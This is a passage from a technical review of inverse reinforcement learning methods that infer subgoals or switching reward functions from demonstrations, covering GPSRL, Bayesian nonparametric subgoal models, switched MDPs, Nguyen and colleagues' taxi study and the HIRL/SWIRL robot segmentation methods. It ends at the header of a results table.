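GPSRL also uses Gaussian processes to represent the value functions. It fits them at states taken from the demonstration, using a model of how each action changes the state, so values far from the demonstration are extrapolations. The candidate subgoals are also demonstrated states, but GPSRL leaves out any state within a distance ε of one already on the list. A larger ε reduces computing time but makes the choice of subgoals coarser.

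The Boltzmann policy has to change as well, because there are infinitely many actions to sum over. GPSRL divides by the largest term instead of the sum:

exp(β Q(s, a)) / max exp(β Q(s, a′)).

It estimates the maximum by trying evenly spaced actions. The best action then scores 1, regardless of how good the others are. If a subgoal is so remote that every action has nearly the same Q-value, any action the expert takes scores close to 1, whereas the usual formula would divide the probability among all the actions. Without adjustment, this score could favour subgoals that don't explain the expert's choice of actions.

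Michini tested GPSRL on a remote-controlled car, which is hard to model because its tyres slip. A person drove it by joystick for 30 seconds, including some skidding turns called drifts. The state was the car's forward and sideways velocity, turning rate and wheel speed, measured 100 times a second. Because the state did not include position, each subgoal was a way of moving rather than a place. With β set to 25, the sampler settled on six subgoals within about 200 iterations. Michini labelled them by hand as stopped, straight, left turn, right turn, left drift and right drift. After ten more 30-second drives with the same kinds of manoeuvre, the number of subgoals was still within two standard deviations of six.

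The number of subgoals GPSRL finds depends on β, however. In another demonstration, the driver made right turns of three different radii, intended as three subgoals. Averaged over 50 trials, GPSRL found one subgoal when β was below 10, about three when it was between 10 and 60, and more when it was higher. Michini suggests measuring a driver's skill by having them try to repeat a single turn and finding the value of β at which a second subgoal appears, which shows how consistent they are. But the same recording could be interpreted as three different turns by a careful driver or one turn repeated by a careless one, so someone has to know either the driver's skill or the number of manoeuvres in advance.

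### Options and waypoints

To reproduce a demonstration, a robot also needs to know when to pursue each subgoal and when to stop. An *option* specifies this with a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping, and GPSRL provides all three. The option for a subgoal can start within ε of any demonstrated state assigned to that subgoal, takes the action with the highest Q-value, and stops within ε of the subgoal. Michini ran three of the six options on the real car without further training, and plots show that the manoeuvres closely matched the driver's. The thesis gives no computing time for the car, but Michini says that the value functions account for most of the computation and that a cluster can compute them in parallel.

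The options still have no order, so the *waypoint method* adds one after BNIRL has finished. It uses the distances between states and subgoals, and the order of events in the demonstration, to set the start and stop conditions so that the options follow the order of the expert's subgoals. According to Šošić and colleagues, the method is fully described in a 2015 journal article by Michini and three co-authors, which presents both the grid and Gaussian process versions of BNIRL.

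In the crossing walk on the nine-cell grid, with a final "stay" recorded in H, the plan would be an option that ends at C followed by one that ends at H. A robot in E goes right during the first option and down during the second. The robot has to remember which option it is following, so the plan works much like state augmentation, except that nobody had to specify beforehand that the robot should remember reaching C.

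The method needs a distance measure, which is easy to define for positions in a room but may be hard for abstract states. It also needs aligned demonstrations with a known order in time. If one person visits the kitchen and then the office while another does the reverse, there is no single order to copy. The expert must also reach the subgoals or come close to them.

Šošić and colleagues also object that order is used only after inference, too late to help distinguish a change of intention from a slip. A spurious subgoal, such as the fifth one in the pedestrian data, would become a place the robot has to visit. Their method, ddBNIRL, uses place and time during inference.

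### How people infer subgoals

The robot experiments show that subgoals can reproduce a movement, but not that a person watching it would infer the same subgoals. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) tests whether people's inferences match those of a related model. The researchers recruited 29 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a simulated warehouse with three destinations and nine items in three rows.

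Each job in the warehouse had one destination and one or two item lists, and a worker followed one list on each trip. A list had one to three items, with at most one from each row. Workers could also pick up other items if this added no steps, so passing an item didn't prove that it was on the list. After a practice job, participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and inferred how many lists there were and what was on them. Some paths included a detour to reach an item, which is strong evidence that it was listed. Others passed the listed items on a shortest route, so no single path was conclusive.

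This model uses a CRP to group whole paths, whereas BNIRL groups single decisions. Each group has an ordered list of subgoals. A path has zero likelihood under a list if it doesn't reach the list's subgoals in order. Otherwise, its likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its moves, each computed for the subgoal the worker is heading for at that point. Nakahashi and colleagues set β to 6 and the CRP's η to 0.015, which strongly favours a few shared lists. They ran 5,000 sweeps of Gibbs sampling and discarded the first 1,000.

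They then correlated the share of participants who chose each item list with the model's probability that the list had produced at least one path. The three rivals saw the same paths:

| Model | How it infers item lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | Groups the paths and infers a list for each group | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planning model on each path separately | 0.644 |
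| Copy | Takes every item on a path as its list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts the share of paths that contain the list | 0.267 |

The models in the top two rows differ only in that the Independent model leaves out the grouping, so the gap between their results shows how much grouping matters. In one job, every path included item 5 and at least one other item. People and the CRP model both inferred that the list was just item 5, while the competing models inferred more lists than necessary. Pooling trips also helps when there are no detours. If a worker would pass a certain item by chance on half of all trips, passing it once is weak evidence that it is on the list, but the probability of passing it by chance on all eight trips is only 1 in 256.

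This is good evidence that people combine assumptions about efficient planning with a preference for few explanations. It is weaker evidence for BNIRL. BNIRL ignores order and must find its subgoals among all the visited states, whereas the participants knew that the subgoals were numbered items and had learned the rules for picking them up. Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios extremely simplistic. They also note that a real worker would tend to choose the more efficient of two lists, while the CRP ignores efficiency.

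A second experiment was entirely simulated. A helper watched a worker set off, inferred the worker's list from earlier trips and the path so far, and fetched one of the items. A completed delivery scored 100 points, minus 2 for each step. With only a few earlier trips to learn from, the helper that used the CRP model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists. Helpers that used the rival models generally scored lower, and their scores varied more across sets of earlier trips.

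## Reward functions that switch as a hidden Markov chain, 2014 and 2015

BNIRL ignores the order of the decisions when it infers subgoals, so it tends to assign the ambiguous first move of the crossing walk (D, E, F, C, B, E, H) to H, although the expert was heading for C. If the intention instead follows a hidden Markov chain and persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the first move belongs to C with a probability of about 0.9, because the second move almost certainly belongs to C.

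In 2014 and 2015, three groups built IRL methods that give each label in a hidden Markov chain its own reward. Researchers have also continued to use the older approach of clustering whole demonstrations, and *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) still uses one reward throughout each demonstration.

### A switching table that can grow

Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava published the *switched MDP* in 2014. It consists of several modes, each an MDP with its own reward, and a Markov chain that selects the mode at each step. The work was part of a US Air Force project on automated surveillance, which Surana and Tannenbaum (2015) describe in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*.

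An ordinary hidden Markov model needs to know the number of modes in advance, because its table of switching probabilities has one row for each. A separate Chinese restaurant process for each row would allow any number of modes, but each row would then invent its own rewards, and no two rows would ever lead to the same one. The hierarchical Dirichlet process avoids this by making all the rows choose from a common menu. Surana and Srivastava used the "sticky" version, which adds a bonus for staying in the current mode. Before the action at the next step is taken into account, the probability of going from mode i to mode j is

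P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α bⱼ + κ [i = j]) / (nᵢ + α + κ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from mode i to mode j elsewhere in the data, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, bⱼ is the overall popularity of mode j, and the bonus κ applies only when j is the current mode. Suppose α is 1, κ is 10, and mode 1 has 20 recorded moves, of which 17 stayed and 3 went to mode 2. If the popularities of the two modes are 0.5 and 0.3, the next step stays in mode 1 with probability 27.5/31, or about 0.89, and goes to mode 2 with probability 3.3/31, or about 0.11. The remaining probability, a little over half a percent, goes to modes that have never followed mode 1, including ones that don't exist yet.

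The sampler redraws the modes, the switching probabilities and the rewards in turn, and redrawing the rewards is expensive. The equations are easiest to see in a simplified version by Jarboui, Gruson-Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Markov Decision Process for MOOC users behavioral inference*, which fixes the number of modes. To update a mode's reward weights θ, their algorithm adds random noise to get a proposal θ′, solves the MDP for θ′, and accepts the proposal with probability

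min(1, L(θ′) P(θ′) / L(θ) P(θ)),

where L is the Boltzmann likelihood of the actions currently assigned to that mode and P is the prior. Unlike BNIRL, the algorithm cannot solve its MDPs before sampling, because nearly every proposal is new. With three modes and one proposal for each per iteration, a run of 5,000 iterations solves 15,000 MDPs.

Surana and Srivastava's test used a simulated city on a grid, with buildings to avoid and three destinations, A, B and C. The reward had four weights, one for the buildings and one for each destination. The simulated people switched between destinations along the way, but were very likely to stick with B once they had chosen it. In runs of 5,000 iterations, the sampler found three clusters of reward weights, one for each destination, and most of its mode labels matched the true ones. Bayesian IRL with a single reward found no weights that explained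 the data well, and its sampler got stuck at a random point where most of the possible moves to other weights were equally poor. Surana and Tannenbaum also report that the switching model recognised a deceptive walker early and predicted where the walker would go next, while the single-reward model's inferences kept changing.

This shows that the sampler can recover switching rewards when its assumptions hold. The simulated people did switch between a few rewards, and the features already identified the three destinations, so the sampler only had to infer which weights were large and when.

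Jarboui and colleagues applied their version to log data from online courses. Experts had sorted the users into seven types, such as "clickers", who never stay on a page for more than five seconds, and "late quitters", who behave like full participants until the last three chapters. The switching model described these types as sequences drawn from three simpler behaviours: exploring, learning and working towards the certificate. A clicker only explores, while a late quitter tends to return to exploring near the end. This reduces seven types to three behaviours, but the researchers had designed one feature for each behaviour, and they write that they expected these results.

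### Skills shared between demonstrations

The switched MDP uses the same switching table for every demonstration. This is a poor fit if one person is making tea and another is making soup, since both may boil water but only the person making soup will chop vegetables. *Nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) lets each demonstration use its own subset of a common library of skills. A skill is a behaviour that pursues one reward.

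Their prior is a beta process, which can be described by another restaurant analogy, the Indian buffet. Each demonstration is a customer and each skill is a dish. The i-th customer takes each previously chosen dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, α/i on average. If three of the first four demonstrations include boiling water, the fifth includes it with probability 3/5. With α = 1, the expected number of different skills in 16 demonstrations is about 3.4. Each demonstration has its own switching table, which covers only its own skills and has a bonus for staying in the current skill.

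Sampling takes even more computation here than in the switched MDP. *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (Ranchod, 2017) describes the first iteration. The sampler puts every step into one skill and runs IRL on all the data. To propose a second skill, it assigns part of a demonstration to the new skill and runs IRL on each of the two groups. It then moves each step to the skill that makes its action more likely, runs IRL on both groups again, and accepts or rejects the second skill by comparing the likelihoods. Judging this one proposal takes four runs of IRL, and each run solves an MDP again every time it adjusts the reward.

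Ranchod and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a car on a three-lane highway switched between hitting as many cars as possible, keeping right while avoiding collisions, and keeping left while avoiding collisions. In the second, a quadrotor in a corridor switched between flying through hoops, avoiding them near the ceiling, and avoiding them near the floor. The switches came at random, with a 2% chance per step on the highway. There were 16 demonstrations of 500 steps in each test, and the sampler ran ten times for 40 minutes each. The reward figures below come from following the learned skills, switching where the method had placed the boundaries, and scoring the result with the true rewards:

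| | Expert | Switching rewards | Switching subgoals | One reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: reward | 39,093 | 37,832 | −5,660 | −14,453 |
| Highway: switches per demonstration | 7.1 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 0 |
| Highway: skills | 3 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Quadrotor: reward | 82,616 | 79,501 | −30,045 | 139 |
| Quadrotor: switches per demonstration | 6.8 | 9.5 | 89.0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor: skills | 3 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 1 |

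With switching rewards, the learner earned about 96% of what the expert earned in both tests. Subgoals did badly because a single target state cannot express "avoid the other cars", and because the quadrotor does not control which hoops come next and so cannot aim for a state that includes them. Ranchod and colleagues built the subgoal method in the table by keeping their own prior and sampler and changing only the kind of reward. The results therefore compare the two kinds of reward directly, but they do not test BNIRL itself. BNIRL's feature-based subgoals might have captured "hit a car", but not avoidance, because they have no negative rewards.

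The method found about eight skills when there were only three. Ranchod attributes this to the ambiguity of IRL, since different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The extra skills were mostly fragments of true ones, so the car still drove well, but a library with three versions of "keep right" is less reusable than intended. Ranchod expects the problem to get worse with larger libraries of similar skills.

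### Switches that depend on the place

In both models, the chance of a switch depends only on the current label, so a driver would be as likely to change plans on an empty road as at a new toll. Nguyen and colleagues made the switching probabilities depend on the state as well, which brought their work closer to Russell and Ng's question about regions of the state space.

Their model has a fixed number of rewards, each a weighted sum of the state's features. When the expert arrives in state s with reward r, it switches to reward r′ with probability τ(r, s, r′), then follows the Boltzmann policy for r′. The label can therefore differ between two visits to the same cell. In the crossing, a high probability of switching from "go to C" to "go to H" on arrival in C is enough for the expert to reach E with the first reward on one visit and the second on the next.

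There are two ways to specify τ. If nothing is known about why the expert switches, each visited state gets its own switching probabilities. If the data include features x(s) that might influence the switch, such as a toll or a traffic jam, the model uses a generalized linear model:

τ(r, s, r′) = exp(ω(r, r′) · x(s)) / (1 + Σ exp(ω(r, r″) · x(s))).

The vector ω(r, r′) holds the weights for going from r to r′. One reward is the reference and has no weights, so its numerator is 1, and the sum runs over all the others. With two rewards, this is ordinary logistic regression.

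In one of their tests, an expert walks towards a destination but may become discouraged at a barrier and turn back. The features are (1, 1) at a barrier and (0, 1) elsewhere, so the second number is a constant. "Return to the origin" is the reference reward, and the weights for continuing to the destination are (−11, 12). At a barrier, the weighted sum is −11 + 12 = 1, so the expert continues with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and turns back with probability 0.269. Elsewhere, the sum is 12, so the expert turns back with probability 1/(1 + e¹²), or about 6 in a million. The minus sign is essential, because with 11 instead of −11 the expert would turn back at a barrier only about once in 10 billion times. The weights for switching from the return journey back to the destination are apparently (13, −12), which make the expert resume with probability 0.731 at a barrier and almost never elsewhere.

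The linear model also needs fewer parameters. With two rewards and 193 states, a separate switching probability for each reward in each state would require estimating 386 numbers, while the linear model with two features has four weights. It can also predict switching probabilities in states the expert never visited, provided their features are known.

### Fitting the model and finding the segments

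Nguyen and colleagues fit the model with EM. The E step makes a forward and a backward pass through each demonstration. It computes the probability γₜ(r) that reward function r was active at step t, and the probability ξₜ(r, r′) that r and r′ were active at successive steps. This takes time proportional to the length of the demonstration multiplied by the square of the number of reward functions.

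The M step is manageable because the expected log-likelihood splits into a sum of terms that share no unknown parameters, so the algorithm can maximise each separately:

- The initial probability of each reward is its average γ at the start of the demonstrations.
- The weights of reward r maximise Σ γₜ(r) log πᵣ(sₜ, aₜ), where πᵣ is the Boltzmann policy for r. This is ordinary IRL in which each action counts in proportion to the probability that r produced it.
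- Separate switching probabilities are ratios of expected counts. If the expert arrived in a cell an expected 8 times with reward r in force and then switched to r′ an expected 2 times, τ(r, s, r′) is 0.25.
- The weights ω of the linear model have no such formula, so the algorithm finds them by gradient ascent.

Updating the reward weights takes the most time, since every gradient step requires new Q-values. If τ never allows a switch, the algorithm reduces to Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering of whole demonstrations.

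Once the parameters are fixed, the Viterbi algorithm divides a demonstration into segments. Six moves and two rewards allow 64 sequences of labels, and the number doubles with every extra move. Viterbi avoids listing them by keeping only the best sequence that ends in each reward at each step. If vₜ(r) is the score of the best sequence ending in r at step t, then

vₜ(r) = πᵣ(sₜ, aₜ) × max over r′ of [vₜ₋₁(r′) × τ(r′, sₜ, r)].

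(The full formula also includes the probability of each movement between states, but this is the same for every sequence of labels and does not affect which one is best.) The table applies this to the crossing, using the action probabilities from the BNIRL example, equal starting probabilities, and a 0.9 chance of keeping the same subgoal at every step:

| Move | Best score ending in C | Best score ending in H |
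|---|---|---|
| Right from D | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Right from E | 0.110 | 0.00004 |
| Up from F | 0.097 | 0.000002 |
| Left from C | 0.00035 | 0.0047 |
| Down from B | 0.00000009 | 0.0041 |
| Down from E | 0.00000008 | 0.0036 |

At the fourth move, the highest-scoring path to H comes from C, even though the switch multiplies its score by 0.1, because the second and third moves make it very unlikely that the demonstrator was already heading for H. The algorithm starts from the higher score in the last row and traces back the choices that led to it, which gives C, C, C, H, H, H. This is the single best sequence, but it doesn't show how close the others were. The γ values from the E step are more informative about the ambiguous first move.

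### Two grids and 59 taxi trips

Grid A has 25 cells of land, water and obstacles. One reward function gives a higher reward for land and the other for water, and both reward reaching the destination. A move succeeds with probability 0.85. The expert can switch reward functions in only two cells, from water to land with probability 0.5 and from land to water with probability 0.7. The algorithm was given the number of reward functions but no features to explain the switches, so it estimated the switching probabilities separately for each cell.

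Averaged over four random sets of demonstrations, the likelihood under the switching model came close to that under the expert's true parameters, especially with many demonstrations. Clustering whole demonstrations did much worse. Some switching probabilities were inaccurate because the expert rarely arrived in the relevant cell with the relevant reward, but for the same reason these errors had little effect on the likelihood.

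For grid B, the grid with barriers, Nguyen and colleagues removed every demonstration that passed through the barrier cell (2, 0) and fitted the linear model to the rest. The estimated switching probabilities were very close to the true ones, even in (2, 0). This is an advantage over separate probabilities for each cell, which can't be estimated for a cell that no demonstration visits. But it is also the easiest case of generalisation, because all barriers have the same features. The model has to give (2, 0) the same probabilities as every other barrier, and in this simulation that was correct. It would have been harder to predict the probabilities for a new kind of obstacle, or for a feature value outside the range in the data.

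The real data were GPS traces from the Comfort taxi company in Singapore, covering 59 taxis with the same origin and destination and matched to a network of 193 road segments. The reward features were which of six named roads a segment belonged to and its distance from the destination. The switching features were the taxi's speed and a constant. Nguyen and colleagues tried three reward functions, but two came out nearly the same, so they used only two.

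One learned reward represents driving directly to the destination. It gives a weight of 35.7 to Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route, and −49 to distance from the destination. The other favours detours, with weights of 30.5 for Depot Road and 23.7 for Jalan Bukit Merah. Drivers rarely switch from the direct reward at any speed, but those with the detour reward tend to keep it at low speed and switch at high speed. The switching model again fitted better than clustering, which produced two versions of the direct reward and none for detours.

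The interpretation of the rewards is less secure than the model's fit, as an example trip from Nguyen and colleagues shows. The driver leaves an expressway slowly, up a sloping slip road, under the detour reward. On turning into Alexandra Road, the driver speeds up and switches to the direct reward, and the rest of the trip, including all of Depot Road, is labelled "direct". So the detour reward explains the decision to leave the shortest route but not the detour itself. Speed is also tied to location, because taxis are slow on the slip road and faster afterwards. The model would find the same association between speed and switching if drivers changed their minds at that junction for some other reason. Nobody asked the drivers what they intended, so there are no true labels to compare with the inferred ones.

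### Whether a larger state would do

The conference published the paper's four anonymous reviews with the authors' reply. The most fundamental objection was that switching rewards might be unnecessary if the state contained more information.

One reviewer proposed adding the current reward's index to the state. Since this index is hidden, the model would become a partially observable MDP (POMDP), for which IRL methods already existed. Nguyen and colleagues replied that such a model needs a rule linking hidden states to observations, which they could not easily specify or learn. A simpler reason to reject the proposal is that the decision maker in a POMDP is unsure of the true state and acts on a guess, whereas a taxi driver knows which route he has in mind and only the analyst has to guess. Surana and Tannenbaum make the same distinction for people who know where they are but whose recorded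 positions are noisy.

Another option is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of a cell and an intention, with one reward over all the pairs. Unlike the expert in the switching model, its expert would foresee its own changes of intention. Nguyen and colleagues rule out foresight because the expert doesn't know the features that cause a switch until it arrives. This is convincing for a toll that has just come into effect, but less so for Grid A, where the switching probabilities belong to two fixed cells and an expert could learn them. The simulated expert ignored them only because the researchers programmed it to. Many everyday sequences also involve foresight. Someone who wants to post a letter and then catch a bus will choose a postbox near the bus stop, but a model that plans for one reward at a time treats the choice of postbox as unrelated to the bus.

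Another reviewer asked why taxi speed wasn't a feature of the reward. The reply was that drivers learn a road's speed only once they are on it, so they cannot use it to plan. The reviewer accepted this and had a higher opinion of the paper afterwards. This is true of the speed at a particular moment, but regular drivers know which roads are usually slow, so average speed could have been a reward feature.

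A third reviewer suspected that clustering failed on the grids because the states had so few features. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that with more features a single reward is sometimes enough, and said they had designed the experiments around cases where it isn't. This is a fair defence of the grid experiments, which show what the method can do when rewards switch, but not of the taxi experiment. Nobody knows whether the taxi drivers switched rewards, and the researchers did not fit a single reward with richer features or with the previous road included in the state. The taxi result therefore shows that two switching rewards beat two fixed ones with the same seven features, but not that switching is needed to explain the drivers' behaviour.

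Suppose an expert in a place like Grid A picks land or water at random, then keeps to that preference at two forks, each with a land branch and a water branch. As in the crossing, a single policy without memory cannot reproduce this behaviour. State augmentation works only if someone thinks to record the first choice. The switching model learns the link between the two choices without anyone specifying what to record.

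But a hidden label holds very little information about the past. Jarboui and colleagues concede that students probably move from exploring to learning because they have seen enough different pages, and that a chapter is worth more on the first visit than on the second. A chain whose switches depend only on the current label, or on the label and the current page, cannot represent how many pages a student has seen. Some behaviour therefore needs both switching rewards and a larger state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) combines the two to study animal behaviour.

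### Other objections in the reviews

Several reviewers disliked having to choose the number of rewards. Nguyen and colleagues pointed to the taxi data, where they had tried three rewards and then reduced the number to two, and named nonparametric methods as future work. Comparing the learned rewards by eye is reasonable when there are two or three. Nonparametric methods remove the need to choose a number, but they do not reliably find the right one. Ranchod and colleagues' nonparametric method found about eight skills instead of three, and in Ranchod's later test with a simulated boat, it found 12 instead of three.

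On local optima, Nguyen and colleagues replied that they had run EM from 15 random starts in each experiment (the published paper gives 20) and kept the best result. Restarts are the standard remedy, though Choi and Kim had found that 100 of them were not enough for clustering in *Mario Bros*. The way Nguyen and colleagues chose the best run is more questionable. They compared runs by the expected log-likelihood that EM maximises in its M step. When a run has converged, the actual log-likelihood equals this quantity plus the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain the labels are. Their criterion therefore favours runs with less uncertain labels, even over runs that explain the data better. Comparing runs by the likelihood itself would have been safer, and they already had an efficient way to compute it.

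Two reviewers objected that the method requires knowing the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. Nguyen and colleagues answered that one could estimate these probabilities by counting transitions in the demonstrations. The requirement is hardly a problem for the taxis, since a driver who chooses an adjacent road gets there. In general, though, counting gives no estimates for actions the expert never took, and Q-values depend on those actions too.

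Ranchod later tested learned dynamics with his own method, using decision trees to generalise from the demonstrations. In the quadrotor simulation, the trees predicted the complete next state correctly less than half of the time, yet the reward fell only from 79,488 to 78,235. With a simulated seven-joint robot arm, the reward fell much further, from 62,314 to 22,112, although the segments were still recognisable. The suggestion in the reply is therefore workable for finding segments but riskier for controlling a machine.

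The last objection was to the measure used in the experiments, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which the algorithm also maximises. A reviewer suggested measuring the value of the learned policy instead. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this requires the true rewards, which are usually unavailable for real data. They were unavailable for the taxi data, but Nguyen and colleagues had written the rewards for both grids themselves. Choi and Kim had already used a value-based measure in 2012, and Ranchod and colleagues used one in 2015.

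The choice matters because clustering is a special case of the switching model. With the same number of rewards, the best switching model fits its training data at least as well as the best clustering, so a higher likelihood on those data is unsurprising. The published score is somewhat more informative than training likelihood because it averages over all available demonstrations, including any that the algorithm did not learn from. But as the training set grows towards the full 59 taxi trips, the score comes to measure only fit to the training data. For the grids, the scores can also be compared with the likelihood under the expert's true parameters, which only the switching model approached. The taxi data have no such benchmark, and a score computed only on unseen trips would have been the obvious substitute.

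## Splitting robot tasks where the motion changes, 2016 to 2019

Methods with switching rewards try to recover what an expert wanted at each step. Sanjay Krishnan, Animesh Garg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, instead used local rewards to help a robot learn a long task by trial and error.

Trial and error is slow when the reward comes late. A simulated car that gets a reward of 1 for parking between two other cars, and 0 otherwise, has nothing to learn from until it parks by accident. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of surgical stitching, where the final scar is what matters but a robot could learn more easily from whether each stitch is right.

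Their solution is to split the task into short steps and reward the robot for approaching the end of each one. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, divide the work into three phases, which find the segments, learn a reward for each segment, and learn a policy. HIRL stands for Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning and SWIRL for Sequential Windowed Inverse Reinforcement Learning. The two methods are nearly the same, and the team published an extended version of SWIRL in 2019. (An unrelated method for animal behaviour has the same acronym, so this one is called windowed SWIRL.)

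*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning For Robotics and Data Science*, a Berkeley dissertation, describes the result as a sequence of short tasks that approximates one long task. The team judged the approximation by how quickly and reliably a robot learned from it. A segment can therefore be useful even if it doesn't match anything the demonstrator had in mind.

### Finding changes of motion

The first phase slides a window of a few consecutive states along each demonstration. In the 2019 version, it subtracts the window's first state from the others, so that each window describes a movement and not a place:

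n(t) = [0, s(t−ℓ+1) − s(t−ℓ), …, s(t) − s(t−ℓ)],

where s(t) is the state at time t and ℓ is the length of the window.

The algorithm then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the windows from all the demonstrations, which treats the data as coming from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. A Dirichlet process lets the number of clouds depend on the data, as the CRP does for the number of subgoals in BNIRL. The algorithm labels each window with its most likely cloud and marks a *transition* wherever the label changes.

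Suppose a gripper moves right by 1 cm per step and then up by 1 cm per step, and each window covers three positions. Every window before the corner contains the displacements (1, 0) and (2, 0), and every window after it contains (0, 1) and (0, 2). The one window that spans the corner contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is closer to the first group, so the label changes one step after the corner.

HIRL justifies this procedure with a model in which motion within each step of the task follows a linear rule, x(t+1) = A x(t) + noise, and the matrix A changes between steps. If consecutive states come from a single Gaussian cloud, the best prediction of the next state is a linear function of the current one, so each cloud can represent one linear rule. The algorithm only has to detect when the rule changes, which takes much less data than estimating the rule. Krishnan and colleagues point out that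 a simple controller steering towards a fixed target produces linear motion and that a new target produces a new pattern, so a change of motion should indicate a change of goal.

### Transition state clustering

A single demonstration contains many transitions that mean nothing, such as a jerk of the hand or a small correction. *Transition state clustering* (TSC) keeps those that recur. It collects the states at which transitions occurred in all the demonstrations and groups them by place and time with another Gaussian mixture. The 2019 version discards any group that lacks a transition from every demonstration. Each remaining group, with centre μ and covariance Σ, defines a *transition region* containing the states for which

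(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ≤ z.

This is an ellipsoid that is wider in the directions in which the demonstrations varied more. The threshold z sets its size.

The team had developed TSC for recordings of robotic surgery, which are messier than most demonstrations. A surgeon may try to insert a needle three times before it goes in. The original algorithm merges the repeated transitions from such attempts if the movements between them are similar and close together. It also groups transitions by place and then by time, because a tool can pass the same point in two different steps of an operation.

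*Transition State Clustering*, by Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, reports that its method recovered known segments 49% more accurately than the alternatives in tests with artificial noise. It also ran 100 times faster than autoregressive models, which predict each state from earlier ones.

The surgical results were more mixed. The team marked six transition points by hand in a task of cutting a circle out of gauze. TSC found seven from ten demonstrations. The extra one was where the operator finished a starting notch and began the main cut. On 39 recordings of suturing, TSC found 23 groups and discarded 11 that appeared in fewer than 80% of the recordings. The early groups matched the steps marked by hand, but some of the later ones didn't, partly because the surgeons pulled the thread in different directions.

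In needle passing, 83% of TSC's groups contained exactly one transition that experts had annotated, and in suturing 73% did. The project page describes these figures as the percentage of annotated transitions that TSC found. They indicate how cleanly the groups separated the transitions, but a method could score 100% and still miss most of them.

### A reward for each segment

The transition regions divide each demonstration into segments, and each segment needs a reward that leads the robot to the next region. The simplest option, which HIRL calls the endpoint model, uses the distance to the region's centre:

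Rᵢ(s) = −‖s − μᵢ‖².

This treats all directions alike. A robot cutting along a line should stay close to the line but has to move a long way along it. The 2019 version therefore weights the directions with a matrix C:

Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀ C (s − μᵢ).

One way to choose C is to invert the covariance of the demonstrated states in the segment, so that deviations are penalised more in directions that varied less. If the standard deviation of the demonstrator's position was 1 mm across the line and 20 mm along it, an error across the line would be penalised 400 times as much as an equal error along it. This method doesn't require the demonstrator's actions, so in principle a robot could learn from video. But low variation can also come from habit. If the demonstrator always happens to hold the tool at the same angle, the reward will penalise other angles too.

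If the actions are known, the team can learn the reward with maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a demonstration d grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(d | R) ∝ exp(Σ R(s, a)).

The algorithm adjusts the reward until a policy that follows it has the same average features as the demonstrations. This requires a model of how actions change the state, which the 2019 version estimates separately for each segment. It counts transitions when the states are discrete and fits a linear model when they are continuous.

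HIRL uses a slightly different reward, f(s, a)·θ + v·φ, in which f holds the ordinary features, v records which regions the robot has reached, and θ and φ are weights. θ stays the same throughout the task, and only the progress bonus, v·φ, changes. The 2019 version fits a separate reward for each segment, so it is closer to the idea of local rewards.

### Why the robot has to remember its progress

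HIRL includes a small grid with two goals, 0 and 1, on either side of a narrow passage. The agent gets the reward at goal 1 only if it has already been to goal 0, so in the passage it should head for goal 0 at first and for goal 1 later. An ordinary learning agent got stuck there. This is the same problem as the two visits to E in the crossing walk.

Adding the two local rewards together doesn't help, because the sum −‖s − μ₁‖² − ‖s − μ₂‖² is highest halfway between the two centres. This would encourage the robot to stop there and reach neither. Learning a separate policy for each step works, but HIRL learned faster on this grid. Separate learners have to learn the same things twice, such as that cells far from both goals are useless.

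HIRL and SWIRL instead add the progress record v to the state. This is state augmentation, but the clustering has already determined what the robot should remember. With four regions, v has four yes-or-no entries. Only five of the 16 combinations can occur because the robot must reach the regions in order, so the larger state space is still manageable.

The robot then learns by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience and doesn't need a model of the environment. Each attempt at the task, called a rollout or an episode, goes as follows:

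1. Start with an empty progress record and the first region as the target.
2. Choose an action, usually the one with the highest estimated Q-value and sometimes a random one.
3. Observe the new state and collect the current target's local reward.
4. If the new state is inside the target region, record this and make the next region the target.
5. Move the estimate Q(s, v, a) closer to Rᵥ(s, a) + max Q(s′, v′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′.
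6. Repeat from step 2 until the robot reaches the last region or runs out of time.

Since v′ may already refer to the next segment, the Q-values account for later steps of the task. So the robot can learn to enter a region in a way that makes the next step easier, which a model that plans for one reward at a time cannot do.

Under the endpoint model, looking ahead can also lead a robot to wait outside a region instead of entering it. Suppose two regions each have a radius of 1 cm, their centres are 10 cm apart, and the robot moves 1 cm per step. If the robot waits just outside the first region, it loses about 1 point per step, or about 200 points in a 200-step episode. If it enters, the second region becomes the target, and the robot loses at least 284 points on the way there. A robot that maximised its total reward would therefore wait. The progress bonus in HIRL's learned reward can prevent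 this. The endpoint model still worked well in most of the team's tests, so the problem may be rare in practice.

### Simulated tests

HIRL compares four learners. The first uses Q-learning with the task's ordinary reward. The second uses a reward from maximum entropy IRL, without segments or memory. The third has segments, memory and the endpoint reward, and the fourth is HIRL itself. The figures below are the highest average reward that each reached during training:

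| Task | Q-learning | IRL | Segments with endpoint reward | HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
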